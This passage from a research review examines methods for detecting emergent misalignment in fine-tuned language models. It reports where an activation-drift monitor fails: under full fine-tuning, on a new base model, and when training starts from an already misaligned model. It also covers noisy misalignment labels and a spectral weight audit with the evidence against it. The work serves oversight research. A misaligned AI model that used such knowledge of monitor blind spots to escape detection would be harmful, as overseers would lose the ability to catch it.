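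The matched sports experiment is a stricter test because the two conditions have the same prompts and number of steps. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, missing four of eight dangerous checkpoints. The experiment is the best evidence that the drift contains information about harmful content and not just about the amount of training.

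The monitor depends heavily on its calibration examples. When calibrated without any harmful-advice data but with the reckless sports answers, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from the advice datasets. When the sports answers were also removed, it missed 68%. Removing both left almost no dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data for three of the four models.

It also failed when the training method or the starting model changed:

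- Under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The drift levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, so its size no longer tracked the progress of misalignment.
- A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 14B, but none of Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model. Recalibration reduced the misses for Qwen 14B to 16.4%.
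- When fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model, the monitor never raised an alarm.

Long benign training caused false alarms. Models trained on ordinary instructions for up to 626 steps stayed below the danger threshold, but an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of their checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps as an input reduced the false alarm rate to at most 2.8%.

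Even when the monitor works, it gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the measured threshold crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main benefit is to show, with little computation, which checkpoints need behavioural tests.

### Noise in the misalignment label

Those behavioural tests are noisy too. Nghiem and colleagues asked each checkpoint 72 questions and sampled one answer to each. If all the answers are usable, a checkpoint is labelled dangerous when at least five are misaligned. If every question had the same chance of a misaligned answer, a model with a true rate of 4% would be labelled dangerous 16% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 8% would be labelled safe 31% of the time. Some of the monitor's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. All six dangerous checkpoints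 that it missed in the sports experiment had measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%.

A second judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the final checkpoint of each of the 36 held-out runs the same safe or dangerous label as the first judge. This is some evidence that the first judge is reliable, but both judges graded the same answers, so their agreement doesn't measure how much the answers would vary if sampled again.

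The choice of questions is another source of error. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that evaluation questions differ in how much misalignment they elicit. In the original study, Betley and colleagues based their main result on eight questions they had selected for interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the misalignment rate was 20% on those eight but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

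Large replications differ on how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using three completions of each of 240 unfinished sentences. Of the 12 open models, two became misaligned with both seeds and three with one seed. The two that became misaligned with both seeds each had more than 200 billion parameters. Across models, the effect increased with size (correlation 0.67).

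*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment across eight models and 13 datasets. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the scores were 0.565 for a Ministral model (14 billion parameters), 0.306 for a Llama model (70 billion), and 0.001 for a Qwen model (27 billion). Each combination of model and dataset was run with only one seed, and the Ministral model also lost general ability, which could account for part of its score.

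Differences in training data explain some of the disagreement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, which is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's mostly negative results in smaller models. Other datasets had much larger effects. A spectral study of a small model fine-tuned on insecure code might therefore have no misalignment to detect.

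A single rate also does not show what kind of misalignment occurred. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, the median pair differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, about four times what resampling the test items would produce. So a spectral measure could predict the overall rate perfectly and still miss a rise in deception.

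### Direct tests of dimension

No 2026 study appears to have tested the participation ratio or effective rank of emergently misaligned models against adequate controls. In the closest result, Li, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that data that weaken safety training are associated with a higher effective rank, whereas a simple low-rank hypothesis would imply a lower one.

Gupta argues that the two can be reconciled, because a concentrated change to the weights can make activations more varied. For example, a model that refuses 200 harmful requests may represent them all in a similar way. If a small change to the weights stops the refusals, the model's activations may vary more because it is preparing a different answer to each request. This explanation is plausible but may be unnecessary, because the two training sets that Li, Li and colleagues compared also differed greatly in answer length.

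### A proposed audit of weight changes

Gupta proposes looking for misalignment in the weights instead, without labelled examples. The proposal contains theorems but no experiments. It models the change in a weight matrix as independent noise plus a rank-r signal, and applies the visibility threshold for spikes to the singular values.

Let q now be the number of columns divided by the number of rows, with the matrix turned so that q is at most 1. A signal direction is visible if its excess variance θ is above σ²√q. If a total excess variance T is spread equally over r directions, each has T/r, so the signal is visible only when

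r < T / (σ²√q).

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with noise variance σ² = 1 and total signal strength T = 16, the signal can be spread evenly over at most about 16 directions before it becomes undetectable. If it lies along one direction, it produces an eigenvalue of about 18, above the noise edge of 4. If it is spread evenly over 32 directions, each has a strength of 0.5, and no eigenvalue rises above the noise edge. The test would therefore separate misaligned updates from benign ones if the misaligned updates were concentrated in a few directions and the benign ones were spread over many.

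The comparison is fair only if T is the same for both updates. Gupta proposes rescaling the two weight changes to the same size, but this doesn't equalise T. In the example, the noise contributes 4,096 to the total variance and the signal only 16, so a benign update with a tenth of the signal would have nearly the same total. Rescaling also multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so it leaves their ratio, and therefore the test result, unchanged.

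A larger problem is that benign updates are concentrated too. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained all the weights of two small models on several kinds of data. The table gives averages over the weight matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The noise row gives the values for the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

| Training data | Stable rank, as a share of the maximum | Squared size in the top direction |
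|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Python code | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Preferences (DPO) | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| Preferences, half of them swapped at random | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Wikipedia with scrambled word order | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.6% |

Every update was far more concentrated than noise, so a search for visible spikes would probably flag all of them. Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update, although it contains nothing harmful and no sentence structure to learn. None of these runs trained a misaligned model, so misaligned updates could still be more concentrated than benign ones on comparable data. But the hypothesis also requires benign updates to be diffuse, and these were not.

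Other kinds of post-training show a similar pattern. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) finds that preference training concentrates its weight changes in a few leading directions, but the weaker tail is still substantial. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports one very large singular value after reinforcement learning, but the effective rank stays high.

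The apparent result depends on the measure here too. Altaf found that the instruction update's stable rank was 78% below that of noise, but its count of singular values above 1% of the largest was only 2% below. The amount of training also mattered. Training on code for as many steps as on instructions, which took more than twice as much code, raised the code update's stable rank by 0.020, while changing the seed and data sample moved it by about 0.001. Since more training on code made the update less concentrated, an audit that treats concentration as a warning sign could mistake a shorter training run for a misaligned one.

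Most published misaligned models can't show whether spectral measures detect emergent misalignment, because researchers trained them with LoRA, which fixes the maximum rank of the weight change. Gupta therefore calls for full fine-tuning, using the same recipe for benign and misaligned runs.

Such a comparison also needs accurate weights and the right starting model. In early runs that stored weights in bfloat16, Altaf found that rounding left 77–98% of the weights unchanged, so the measured update was largely an artefact. Altaf also found that the main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model was unrelated to the released fine-tuned version, with a cosine of 0.00 between their weights. The difference between the two had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 for the real fine-tuning update.
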